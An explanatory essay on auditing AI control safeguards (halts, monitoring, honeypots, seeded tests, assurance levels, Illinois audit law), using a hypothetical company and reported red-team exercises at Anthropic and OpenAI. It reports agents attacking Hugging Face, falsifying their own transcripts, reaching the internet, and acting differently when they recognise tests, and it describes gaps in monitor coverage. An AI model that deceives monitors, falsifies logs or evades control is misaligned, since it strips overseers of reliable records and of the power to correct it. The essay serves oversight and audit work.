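OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice on safeguards from their approval. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees leadership's decisions. But the leaders who approve safeguards are also responsible for product launches, so the committee is an important check on them. An auditor could learn a lot from cases where leadership rejected the group's advice and from how the committee responded.

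### Who can halt the agent

At Calderbrook, anyone on the security rota can halt the coding agent without asking permission, but only the head of security can restart it, and has to give a written reason. Halting is easier than restarting because a needless one-hour halt delays about 55 sessions, whereas failing to halt the agent when necessary could let sabotage into the software that pays customers' employees. The company also promises not to penalize anyone for a false alarm, since people who fear blame will hesitate to halt the agent.

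OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halt mechanism the company has built for its research, a central system connected to every research workload that runs a model. It stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system stops a job. The monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identity. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because that software stores permissions for a short time. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

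This design supports separation of duties. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the halt works whether or not researchers have built a stop function into their own programs. Researchers who want a run to finish therefore can't block the halt by leaving that function out, even by accident.

Output also stops if Control Room itself fails. 凤凰网 adds that shutting Control Room down or tampering with it has the same effect. Calderbrook likewise decided that unreviewed work should wait. In November, Control Room's automatic refusal covered all of OpenAI's frontier research tasks, and the company was still extending it to other research. An auditor would have to test the ordinary halt and the automatic refusal separately, because their scopes differ.

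"Within 35 seconds of a decision" is good control wording because it gives a number and a clear starting point, but it doesn't limit the time taken to decide. On September 20, 2026, a research model gained limited access to the internet through a configuration error. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work did not stop until 2.5 hours after that. A faster switch would not have shortened the time people took to decide.

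By then OpenAI already had its 30-minute limit for ruling out or acting on highest-priority alerts. If the September alert had that priority, the pause came about two hours late. An auditor would first check the alert's priority, then ask whether what OpenAI called "expected to pause" was a requirement or only a hope. OpenAI has since described a way to handle the most urgent decisions without people. According to EconoTimes, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work if a research model reaches the internet.

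Reviews between stages are a slower kind of halt. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. The move to internal deployment is a large one because employees can then use the model with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Before this move, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, partly by replaying records of past coding work.

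A review that every model passes is weak evidence of a working control, so cases where a model was refused are especially useful. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says it has delayed some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. To rely on this, an auditor would need the standard as it stood before the review, the results that fell short of it, and the name of the person who refused approval. 日本時事新聞 reports that the Safety Advisory Group sometimes examines decisions about moving between stages. A control statement would have to specify which decisions the group must examine, so that an auditor could check whether it did.

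### When AI systems build or run the control

OpenAI expects AI models to drive most of its security work soon, including defense against other models. The company already has teams of its models try to break out of its research environments to test the barriers. Relying on models may be the only way to keep up with fast and capable agents, but it complicates ownership of the controls.

If a routine bug crashed Calderbrook's monitoring service during long sessions, a busy engineer might assign the repair to the coding agent, which handles most repairs. An untrusted model would then be rewriting the control on itself. Calderbrook therefore bars every model on its untrusted list from changing the monitor, the gateway or the logs. This rule is precise enough to be enforced by the repository.

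A trusted model may help to build the monitor, but the trust decision has to cover that use explicitly, because a model that is fit to review code may not be fit to write the monitor. The repository records which model version wrote each change, and a person outside engineering approves the change. That person may not fully understand a long change, so it helps to keep the monitoring software small enough to read in full. At some companies, only untrusted models may be able to do the work well. Those companies would have to choose between a simpler monitor built by people and a better one built by an untrusted model, which is a weakness they should disclose in the control statement.

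AI systems also run controls day to day. In OpenAI's monitoring, simple detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, and people receive the most serious alerts. When an automated investigator dismisses a concern, it makes a decision that a person might have made differently. Calderbrook lets its trusted model sort alerts by severity, but only a person can close one. Each month the head of security also has someone read 50 sessions that the model did not flag.

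Koch's tuple is useful here because it separates the party that acts from the owner. An AI agent can be the acting party but not the owner, because the owner has to be accountable and a company can't discipline a model or call it before the board. If the trusted model fails to flag a harmful session, the head of security is still accountable for the failure.

### Keeping honeypot evidence confidential

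If Calderbrook published its honeypot tasks as audit evidence, the text could end up in the training data of later models, and the company would have to design new ones. Publishing other evidence about the honeypots is much less risky. Calderbrook can report how many tests it ran each quarter, how many were valid, how often the agent misbehaved and how quickly someone decided what to do, without revealing what any test looked like.

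The content can go into a restricted annex, which the auditor reads on the company's premises and nobody else outside the company sees. The public then has to rely on the auditor's judgment. This is a serious drawback for honeypots, because their realism is the quality that is hardest to define and most needs a range of expert opinion. An outside researcher who would have spotted an implausible test never sees it. The company may also be tempted to move embarrassing results into the annex along with the sensitive ones.

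Charnock and colleagues propose a good rule for limiting that temptation. The developer would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information from an evaluator's report. The evaluator would keep editorial control and would tell readers whether any redaction was material to the conclusions, without revealing what was removed.

An annex is also useful only if the auditor can see it. OpenAI's chief executive said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors and includes protocols for resolving disputes and timing publication. A company that promises a restricted annex should likewise settle in advance who will resolve disputes over documents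 it refuses to show the auditor.

Calderbrook could instead delay disclosure and publish each honeypot in full after retiring it. Everyone can eventually examine the evidence, but perhaps too late to act on it. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released in September 2026, included six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. A six-month-old result may describe a model the company has already replaced. Delay also needs a firm limit, or a company could keep a honeypot secret indefinitely by never retiring it. Calderbrook sets the limit at 12 months.

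Who can extend the delay also matters. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements. That is better than leaving the choice to the team whose model misbehaved, but the group is still part of the company. Calderbrook requires the auditor's written agreement for any extension and publishes the number of extensions each year.

Annexes and delays work best together, with the auditor reading everything immediately and the public reading it within a year. Calderbrook can also publish a hash of each quarter's honeypot plan before the quarter begins. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but when the plan is published a year later, anyone can check that the company didn't rewrite it after seeing the results.

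## What auditors can verify: existence, operation and effectiveness

An auditor who arrives at Calderbrook with the four control statements has to ask whether each safeguard exists, whether it operated for the whole period, and whether it would stop or catch a hostile model. Each question is harder to answer than the last. Similarly, fire inspectors can see a building's sprinklers and read the maintenance log, but they can't set the building on fire to test them. They rely instead on laboratory tests in which manufacturers burn furniture, because a laboratory fire behaves much like an office fire. Planted sabotage may not resemble real sabotage as closely.

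The question about a hostile model is about design effectiveness. It comes last here because someone has to run experiments to answer it.

### Evidence for each safeguard

| Safeguard | Does it exist? | Did it operate all period? | Would it stop or catch a hostile model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted monitoring | One session followed from the gateway to its review result; the signed trust decision | A completed review for every session in the gateway's log; dates for each version of the monitor | Share of seeded tests that reach a person and that the person escalates; attacks by outside experts |
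| Editing | The original and edited versions of one piece of code | Released code that matches the edited version in every session | Share of planted harmful code that the editor removes |
| Resampling | The written rule and one stored set of outputs | The number of outputs for each listed task, compared with the rule | How often the comparison singles out a planted harmful output, including when several outputs share the flaw |
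| Honeypots | The schedule and the list of informed people | The schedule compared with the gateway's log; a decision on each case of misbehavior | Whether the tests expose a model known to misbehave |

Checking that a safeguard exists might take a day. The auditor should still insist on seeing a real example, such as one session with its review result, because a configuration file only shows what someone intended. Checking that the safeguard operated requires an independent record of the whole period, which Calderbrook's gateway log provides.

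The experiments in the last column vary in how much they can prove. Editing is fairly easy to test, since the tester knows which lines are harmful and can see whether they are gone. Honeypots are much harder to test, because they don't block anything and work only if a model that misbehaves in ordinary work would also misbehave in the test. Calderbrook could train a copy of its agent to misbehave in known ways and see whether the honeypots expose it. Failure would be a clear warning, but success would prove less, because a model deliberately trained to misbehave may be easier to expose than one that developed the behavior some other way.

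### METR's three weeks at Anthropic

Effectiveness is the hardest of the three to verify, and METR has tried to do so at a real company. In March 2026, METR staff member David Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security that Anthropic uses for its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, meaning one in which outside evaluators get employee-like access inside the developer. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and made staff available to answer his questions. The exercise produced a 26-page report for the company.

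Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses. Some affected which work the monitoring covered, and others affected how reliably the reviewing models judged it. Anthropic has since patched some of them, one within a day. METR judged that none severely undermined the major claims in Anthropic's sabotage risk report for its Opus 4.6 model. That judgment is the closest the exercise came to an audit opinion, because METR compared findings with claims the company had already made.

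Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a highly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but thought it much less likely to catch any individual attack. Rein gave no detection rate, but suppose a monitor has an independent 30% chance of catching each attack. Over ten attacks, the probability that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, yet it misses seven of the ten on average. Whether this monitor is effective depends on the written objective. It would do well at revealing a hostile model within a few weeks but would fail Calderbrook's objective, which is to keep harmful work away from products.

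Some of the reassurance came from the agents' limitations. In one test, models had to tell 16 good ideas for subverting Anthropic's controls from 16 bad ones. The best model scored 59%, not much better than guessing, while a human researcher got about 90% right on a sample of 12. The samples were small, but the results fit the rest of what Rein saw. He also wrote that a substantial part of his confidence in the monitoring depended on agents not knowing how it worked. Anthropic has built more capable models since then, so an auditor couldn't assume the March conclusion holds for them.

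The exercise covered a subset of Anthropic's systems at one time, so it can't show whether the monitoring operated throughout a quarter or a year. It also doesn't show that Anthropic is worse protected than its competitors. Wiblin (2026) points out in a summary for the 80,000 Hours podcast that Anthropic was just the first company to invite an outside analyst to stress-test its systems.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

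METR's work inside OpenAI included an incident investigation. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between July 29 and August 16. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), lists their evidence: about 1,300 agent transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not query the model mainly responsible or retrieve data from OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, but they could request more information and sometimes received it.

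The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack. How they checked their evidence is more useful to an auditor. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then drew 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the transcript each one came from. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. An auditor could test the coverage of almost any log this way, provided there is a second record to sample from.

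Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately falsified. All the cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they could not rule out falsifications that were harder to detect. In the Hearsay experiments, researchers had made the logging software record false entries, whereas here the agents falsified entries unprompted. Rein (2026) concludes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat an agent's transcripts as untrusted input, and the systems that record them as security-critical infrastructure. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept transcripts alone as proof that a safeguard operated.

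The investigators also had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. In six days, the investigators learned a good deal about what the agents under investigation had done. But the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was expressly out of scope, so the investigation did not establish whether OpenAI's monitoring would catch another attempt.

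A separate exercise, from July 21 to August 11, did examine the monitoring. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee stress-tested it with access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions, interviewed about a dozen staff, and found new weaknesses. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a 61-page internal report that focused on how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle interfere with the monitoring.

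*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports METR's estimates of monitoring coverage. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, 99.2% of internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. For another channel, which carried agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. Two specialists with three weeks and access to the code could not narrow that range further, so even establishing where a control exists can be hard in a large company. Eligible sessions may also go unreviewed, for example if the monitor crashes.

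These figures describe the system on and before July 21, while OpenAI was expanding it. OpenAI told METR that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that METR has not evaluated this. An auditor would want to repeat the original tests on the patched system. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) quotes METR's standard that the monitoring must "withstand deliberate, strategic, and sustained attacks" from the company's own agents.

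### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Most people who care about these safeguards don't work at a developer, so they have to judge from what developers publish. GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reviewed this material in its 2026 paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. Offline monitoring happens after an agent has acted, so it can detect harm but can't prevent the action itself. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring. Both companies assess their monitors with synthetic attacks, a kind of seeded test that uses transcripts constructed to contain the sort of harmful action a misaligned model might take.

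Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks. It does not report how many of them reach a person, and later filters can discard a transcript that a monitor has flagged. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. A smoke alarm that sounds whenever somebody in the room has already seen flames would also score 100%. GovAI concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of either system, and recommends that companies:

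1. report what fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment;
2. report what fraction of synthetic attacks the monitoring pipeline sends to a person;
3. report what fraction of those the human reviewers escalate;
4. report how long it takes to detect an attack;
5. make the synthetic attacks similar to the real attacks they stand in for.

The fraction monitored is evidence of operation. The other figures concern effectiveness, and GovAI states that the two fractions for synthetic attacks are informative only if those attacks resemble real ones. The list should probably also include false alarms, because a pipeline that escalated every transcript would score perfectly on both fractions, but its reviewers would soon stop reading carefully.

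OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published after the review, describes several layers of automated review followed by a human response. It also describes three ways to evaluate these layers: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system. Recorded incidents are an improvement over employee reports because at least some of the incidents involved agents that caused serious harm.

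### Claims for embedded evaluators to test

Evaluators with inside access still have to decide what to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer, an approach that builds partly on auditing in other industries. In November, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, applied this approach to monitoring. Their six claims about detection include the following:

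- **Coverage:** the developer has monitors in all internal deployment contexts.
- **Capability:** if a rogue internal deployment occurred, meaning a model running inside the developer's systems without authorization, monitors would detect it.
- **Trust:** the monitors are trusted.

The claim that monitoring covers every context is about existence when an evaluator checks a single day, and about operation when it has to hold for a whole quarter. It is the easiest of these claims to refute, since one unmonitored context disproves it. METR's estimates for July suggest that it would have been false at OpenAI that month.

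A capability claim concerns what a control would do if the model were hostile. A quarter without incidents can't support that claim, so evaluators have to create the condition by planting examples of hostile behavior. An auditor would also want a detection rate and a time limit, because a control that "would detect" hostile behavior might do so only half the time and after a month.

Trusting a model as a reviewer raises questions of existence, operation and effectiveness. Auditors can answer the first two from the signed trust decision and its dates. Effectiveness depends on whether the model deserves that trust, which is awkward to assess because it may share flaws with the agent it reviews. monika_j and Hobbhahn note that developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

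The proposal also covers whether the developer would disclose an incident appropriately, which an auditor can check against records of past incidents. It deliberately leaves out containment, such as sandboxes and blocking. At Calderbrook, an evaluator could therefore confirm the claims about detection without learning whether the gateway holds back unreviewed work or whether editing removes harmful code.

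The earlier claims in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) include one that models never attempted subversion during internal deployment. Although this claim is about the models, the evidence for it depends on the monitoring. If a monitor covered 80% of a model's work and recognized half of the attempts in that work, it would notice only 40% of all attempts, so finding none would be weak evidence that there were none. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, partly to investigate whether such attempts occur.

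### Calderbrook's figures

Suppose an auditor tests Calderbrook's monitoring for June. The gateway's log lists 40,000 sessions whose output left the workspace. The auditor's program matches 39,400 of them to a completed review, so coverage is 98.5%. This figure has no margin of error because the program checked every session.

Calderbrook's control statement counts any release without a completed review as a failure, so a 98.5% review rate still leaves 600 failures. Unless the monitoring service lost some of its records, the claim that it reviewed every session in June is false. The auditor should then find out where the 600 sessions came from. At about 55 sessions an hour, an 11-hour outage would account for all of them, and the missed sessions would be an ordinary mix of work. But if they were every session from the team that maintains the payment database, the monitor had no coverage of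 some of the company's most sensitive code, and the overall percentage would not show this.

The security team also runs 300 seeded tests while the auditor observes. The monitor sends 285 (95%) to a person, and people escalate 270 of those and dismiss 15, so the whole pipeline catches 90% of the tests. Reporting only the monitor's 95% would overstate the pipeline's effectiveness. Calderbrook can improve the reviewing model to address the 15 cases it missed, but for the 15 that people dismissed, it has to find out whether its staff were rushed, badly trained or misled by a poor summary.

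With only 300 tests, chance could have made the result a little better or worse than the pipeline's true rate. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed rate of 0.9, *n* is 300, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The resulting interval is about 86% to 93%. An auditor could therefore report that the pipeline catches at least 80% of tests like these, but a claim of 95% would be inconsistent with the evidence.

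Even if the monitor missed nothing in 300 tests, auditors couldn't rule out a miss rate just under 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the true miss rate were 1%, the probability of 300 catches in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. To rule out a miss rate above 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 tests without a miss. A 1% miss rate may be too high when a miss could cause severe harm. At that rate, if a model made 100 independent attempts at sabotage, the monitor would have about a 63% chance of missing at least one.

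Multiplying coverage by the pipeline's success rate gives the share of sabotage Calderbrook would catch (0.985 × 0.90, or 89%) only if sabotage is as likely in reviewed sessions as in unreviewed ones. That assumption is reasonable for random faults but not for an adversary.

### How planted sabotage may differ from the real thing

The interval of 86% to 93% accounts for luck in which tests the team drew, but not for the possibility that all of them were too easy. If real sabotage by Calderbrook's agent were subtler than anything in the test set, the true rate could be 40%, and running ten times as many tests of the same kind would narrow the interval without moving it closer to the true rate.

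The tests may also be too similar to count as independent. Suppose two people in the risk office thought of 30 kinds of sabotage and wrote ten versions of each, and for each kind the pipeline caught either all ten versions or none. Calderbrook would then have only 30 independent results, 27 of them catches, and the interval would widen to about 74% to 97%. An auditor should therefore ask how many distinct kinds of sabotage the tests cover and who thought of them.

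The inference is weaker when models can recognize that they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate of this awareness was 1% to 2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed the awareness and decreased when they added it. A model that can also deceive may appear benign in an evaluation and act differently once deployed, according to Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, and more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they have noticed the test.

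This affects honeypots most. If the agent passes 50 of them, it may be well behaved, or it may have recognized them. To test monitoring, the tester can plant a finished transcript, so it doesn't matter whether the untrusted agent would have recognized the test. But the reviewing model might recognize it and examine the transcript more carefully than ordinary work. Calderbrook can reduce this risk by mixing the tests into normal traffic and giving them the same format.

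There are also few known real cases to compare the tests with. A bank can check its fraud detection tests against thefts that customers later report. Nobody reports to Calderbrook that an agent has quietly weakened its code, so sabotage that the monitor misses may never come to light. The incidents of July 2026 supply some real examples, but because these are the ones people discovered, a test set built from them would underrepresent whatever is hardest to discover. GovAI raises the same objection to employee reports.

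A 90% catch rate in testing is a lower bound on what the monitor would catch in deployment if the tests are harder than anything the agent would attempt, and closer to an upper bound if they are easier. In a forum comment about a benchmark for monitors, monika_j explained that it uses the best attacks its designers can devise. It therefore measures how well a monitor performs on their hardest tests, and doesn't estimate the probability that an attack in deployment would go undetected. At Calderbrook, the panel that judges the tests each quarter should state whether it believes they are harder or easier than real sabotage, and why. An auditor would learn more from any disagreement among the panel's members than from the percentage.

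Any measure of a monitor's effectiveness will go out of date. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A detection rate measured in June may therefore overstate how well the same monitor would do against a model that arrives in December. Calderbrook's test results should expire along with its trust decisions.

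### Why imperfect tests are worth running

Calderbrook's board has to decide how much access to give the agent, and without tests it would have to rely on an assurance from the people who built the monitor. There is still a real danger that the board could read "90%", forget the conditions and give the agent wider access. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

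Failures are informative even when the tests are imperfect. A monitor that misses crude planted sabotage will probably miss subtle sabotage too, so Calderbrook can act on its 30 failures without first settling how realistic the tests are. Catches prove less, for the reasons above, but they rule out a monitor that is broken or checks the wrong thing. Repeating the same tests after each change would also show whether the pipeline had become worse, even if its true detection rate is unknown.

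Publishing the conditions along with the number is the best protection against misreading. Calderbrook could report that in June its pipeline escalated 270 of 300 seeded tests, which contained 30 kinds of sabotage devised by people outside engineering, and that 600 sessions went out without a review. It could also state that the result applies to one version of the agent and one of the monitor. A critic can dispute each part of that report or ask for better tests. A critic could dispute much less in the statement "We monitor all code that the agent writes", which would also have been false in June.

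## Who audits, with what access, and what they can conclude

Either Calderbrook's own staff or an outside auditor could have counted the 600 unreviewed sessions in June, and both would have got the same number. But a customer deciding whether to trust that number would want to know who counted the sessions, who paid them, and whether anyone at Calderbrook could have kept bad news out of the report.

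### Internal auditors, compliance auditors and embedded evaluators

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, not to the managers whose work they check. External compliance auditors are outside firms that compare the company's conduct with a law, a standard or its own written commitments. Embedded evaluators are also outsiders, but they work inside the company and mostly investigate how effective its safeguards are.

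| | Internal audit | External compliance audit | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Reports to the board, but the company employs the auditors | An outside firm, which the company usually chooses and pays | An outside organization that needs the company's consent to stay |
| Expertise | AI specialists are close at hand, but the company may have little experience of auditing | Strong on records and procedures; may have to hire AI specialists | Strong on AI safety and on attacking systems; less used to giving formal opinions |
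| Access | Potentially everything, all year | Whatever the law or the contract grants | Systems, staff and documents, sometimes for only a few weeks |
| Readers | The board and senior managers | The board and sometimes regulators; the public may get a redacted version | The company; the public gets whatever the terms allow |

Internal auditors can return repeatedly to check whether a problem has been fixed, and sensitive material can stay inside the company. Outsiders may still distrust an audit that the company conducts on itself. An auditor recruited from the safety team may also have to check a control they helped design, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period.

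Gomez and colleagues also compare ways of staffing the internal audit department. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. For AI developers, they favor an internal head of audit who can bring in outside specialists. Calderbrook's head of audit could then read the honeypot tasks personally and give a specialist only the information needed to judge the method. This protects the tasks, but the specialist's opinion would depend partly on the head of audit's account of them.

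Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance by itself. That seems right, but the board also needs assurance, and more often than an outside firm is likely to visit.

Compliance auditors are well suited to checking whether Calderbrook reviewed every session, but they are more likely to go wrong if they examine only the paperwork. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit bureau that had documented policies for handling security risks but left a known flaw unpatched. Attackers exploited that flaw in 2017.

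Embedded evaluators can examine more than documents and can start before a model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. But an evaluator who visits for three weeks can't say whether a control ran all year. Calderbrook would do best to have internal auditors match the logs every month, an outside firm repeat some of that work and sign an opinion each year, and an embedded team attack the monitor.

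### How much an audit takes on trust

All auditors have to take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much an audit took on trust. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | What the auditor takes on trust | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | Most of what the company says about its practices | $300,000 to $600,000 |
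| 2: moderate assurance | Months | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3: high assurance | Several years | That the auditor's monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high assurance | Continuous | That nobody has an unknown way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

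At level 3, auditors could examine any system or decision and would track the company's computing power closely enough to notice a large undisclosed training run. Level 4 adds hardware checks, surprise inspections, and several audit teams that work independently of one another. It is meant to convince even someone who expects the company to cheat, such as a rival government checking compliance with a treaty.

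In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible. Both depend on methods that need more research, such as reliable accounting for computing power, and on a degree of access that companies and auditors have not yet arranged. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if significant investment began soon. In the meantime, they recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

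Brundage and colleagues don't match these levels to the questions of existence, operation and effectiveness, but their descriptions suggest that Level 1 is enough to establish that a safeguard exists in one system, provided the auditor sees a real session go through it. An auditor who reads only the documentation at this level can't tell whether practice differs from it.

A level 2 auditor can check whether the safeguard operated throughout a period if the question concerns one system with good records. A claim about every agent in the company probably needs a level 3 auditor, because level 2 auditors may never learn of a system that nobody mentions. At Calderbrook, for instance, the gateway log is a complete list of agents only if none operate outside the gateway.

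Higher levels help an auditor judge effectiveness only up to a point, though serious attack testing starts at level 2. A level 4 auditor could establish that every record at Calderbrook was genuine and still not know whether the planted sabotage resembled real sabotage. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of evaluation and the independence of the field. The higher levels address the doubts about independence much more than those about the science.

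METR's March exercise at Anthropic fits no single level. It was as short as a level 1 audit, but METR had access to internal systems, which level 1 doesn't include. An auditor should state a level for each finding, since a single level for the whole report could mislead readers.

### Deception by the company and deception by the model

The upper assurance levels are designed to detect deception by the company, whereas AI control is designed to handle possible deception by the model. Evidence that is strong against one kind of deception can be weak against the other.

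Calderbrook's gateway log protects well against the coding agent, which can't change it, but poorly against Calderbrook's executives, who could order the infrastructure team to delete the 600 embarrassing sessions. An outsider who held a hash of the log could detect the deletion. The hash would not reveal a false statement that the agent had written into its own transcript before the hash was made.

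An honest company can therefore mislead an auditor. Agents had falsified entries in some of the transcripts that investigators read at OpenAI, and a company could hand over such transcripts in good faith. Its staff would give sincere but wrong answers in interviews, and the auditor would see none of the usual signs of dishonesty, such as evasive managers or contradictory minutes. Whistleblower rewards and surprise inspections work on people, but against a deceptive model an auditor needs independent records, seeded tests, and checks for whether the model is hiding what it can do.

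Apollo Research lists four claims that developers must be able to make about scheming, including that they would detect subversive reasoning. A developer could believe this and be wrong, because the claim depends on the model's written reasoning staying legible. The worst case is when the developer also wants a clean report, because it then has little reason to question transcripts that show no subversive reasoning.

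Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted in July 2026, treats false statements by developers separately from deception by models. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

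### What Illinois requires

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) reports that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The audit rule, part of SB 315, applies to a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Calderbrook would be exempt unless it had trained such a model itself, however much it relied on another company's model.

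A developer must hire a third party to audit its compliance every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent, which includes experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.

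The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the company has published. To protect secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict notes and copies. The law doesn't expressly mention interviews, live systems or a right to run tests. An auditor could argue that "materials" include a running monitor, but would be wise to settle this in the contract.

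The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, with an explanation of any material deviation;
- a detailed assessment of its internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to implement them;
- the audit's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature.

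The internal-controls assessment is the most promising part for AI control. An auditor could use it to ask whether a safeguard has a named owner and whether that person can really stop an agent when an important release is due.

The law doesn't define substantial compliance. If a developer promised to review every session and reviewed 98.5%, one auditor might call that substantial compliance, while another might disagree after learning that the unreviewed sessions all involved the most sensitive code. A written rule on what counts as failure, like Calderbrook's, would help the auditor but wouldn't settle the legal question.

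Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The state therefore doesn't automatically see more than the public does. Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

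### Passing an audit with weak safeguards

A developer could probably pass this audit with weak safeguards if it promised little in its published framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight, but the law sets no minimum safeguard for that risk.

Suppose one developer promises to review every session and reviews 98.5%, while another promises to "monitor internal use as appropriate" and reviews 5%. An auditor might have to report a material deviation at the first developer, and the state could fine it for breaking its own framework. The same auditor might find no deviation at the second. A lawyer would therefore probably advise either developer to make vaguer promises.

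But several provisions discourage vagueness. The framework is public, so customers and critics can see how vague it is. It must also explain how the company incorporates recognized standards and best practices, which will be harder to do vaguely as standards for AI agents improve. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The internal-controls assessment is the best safeguard against empty promises because it doesn't depend on the framework's contents. A candid auditor could write that a 5% review rate is weak. However, the law sets no penalty for an unfavorable assessment, and companies may redact details to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets, which could often justify redacting details of monitoring.

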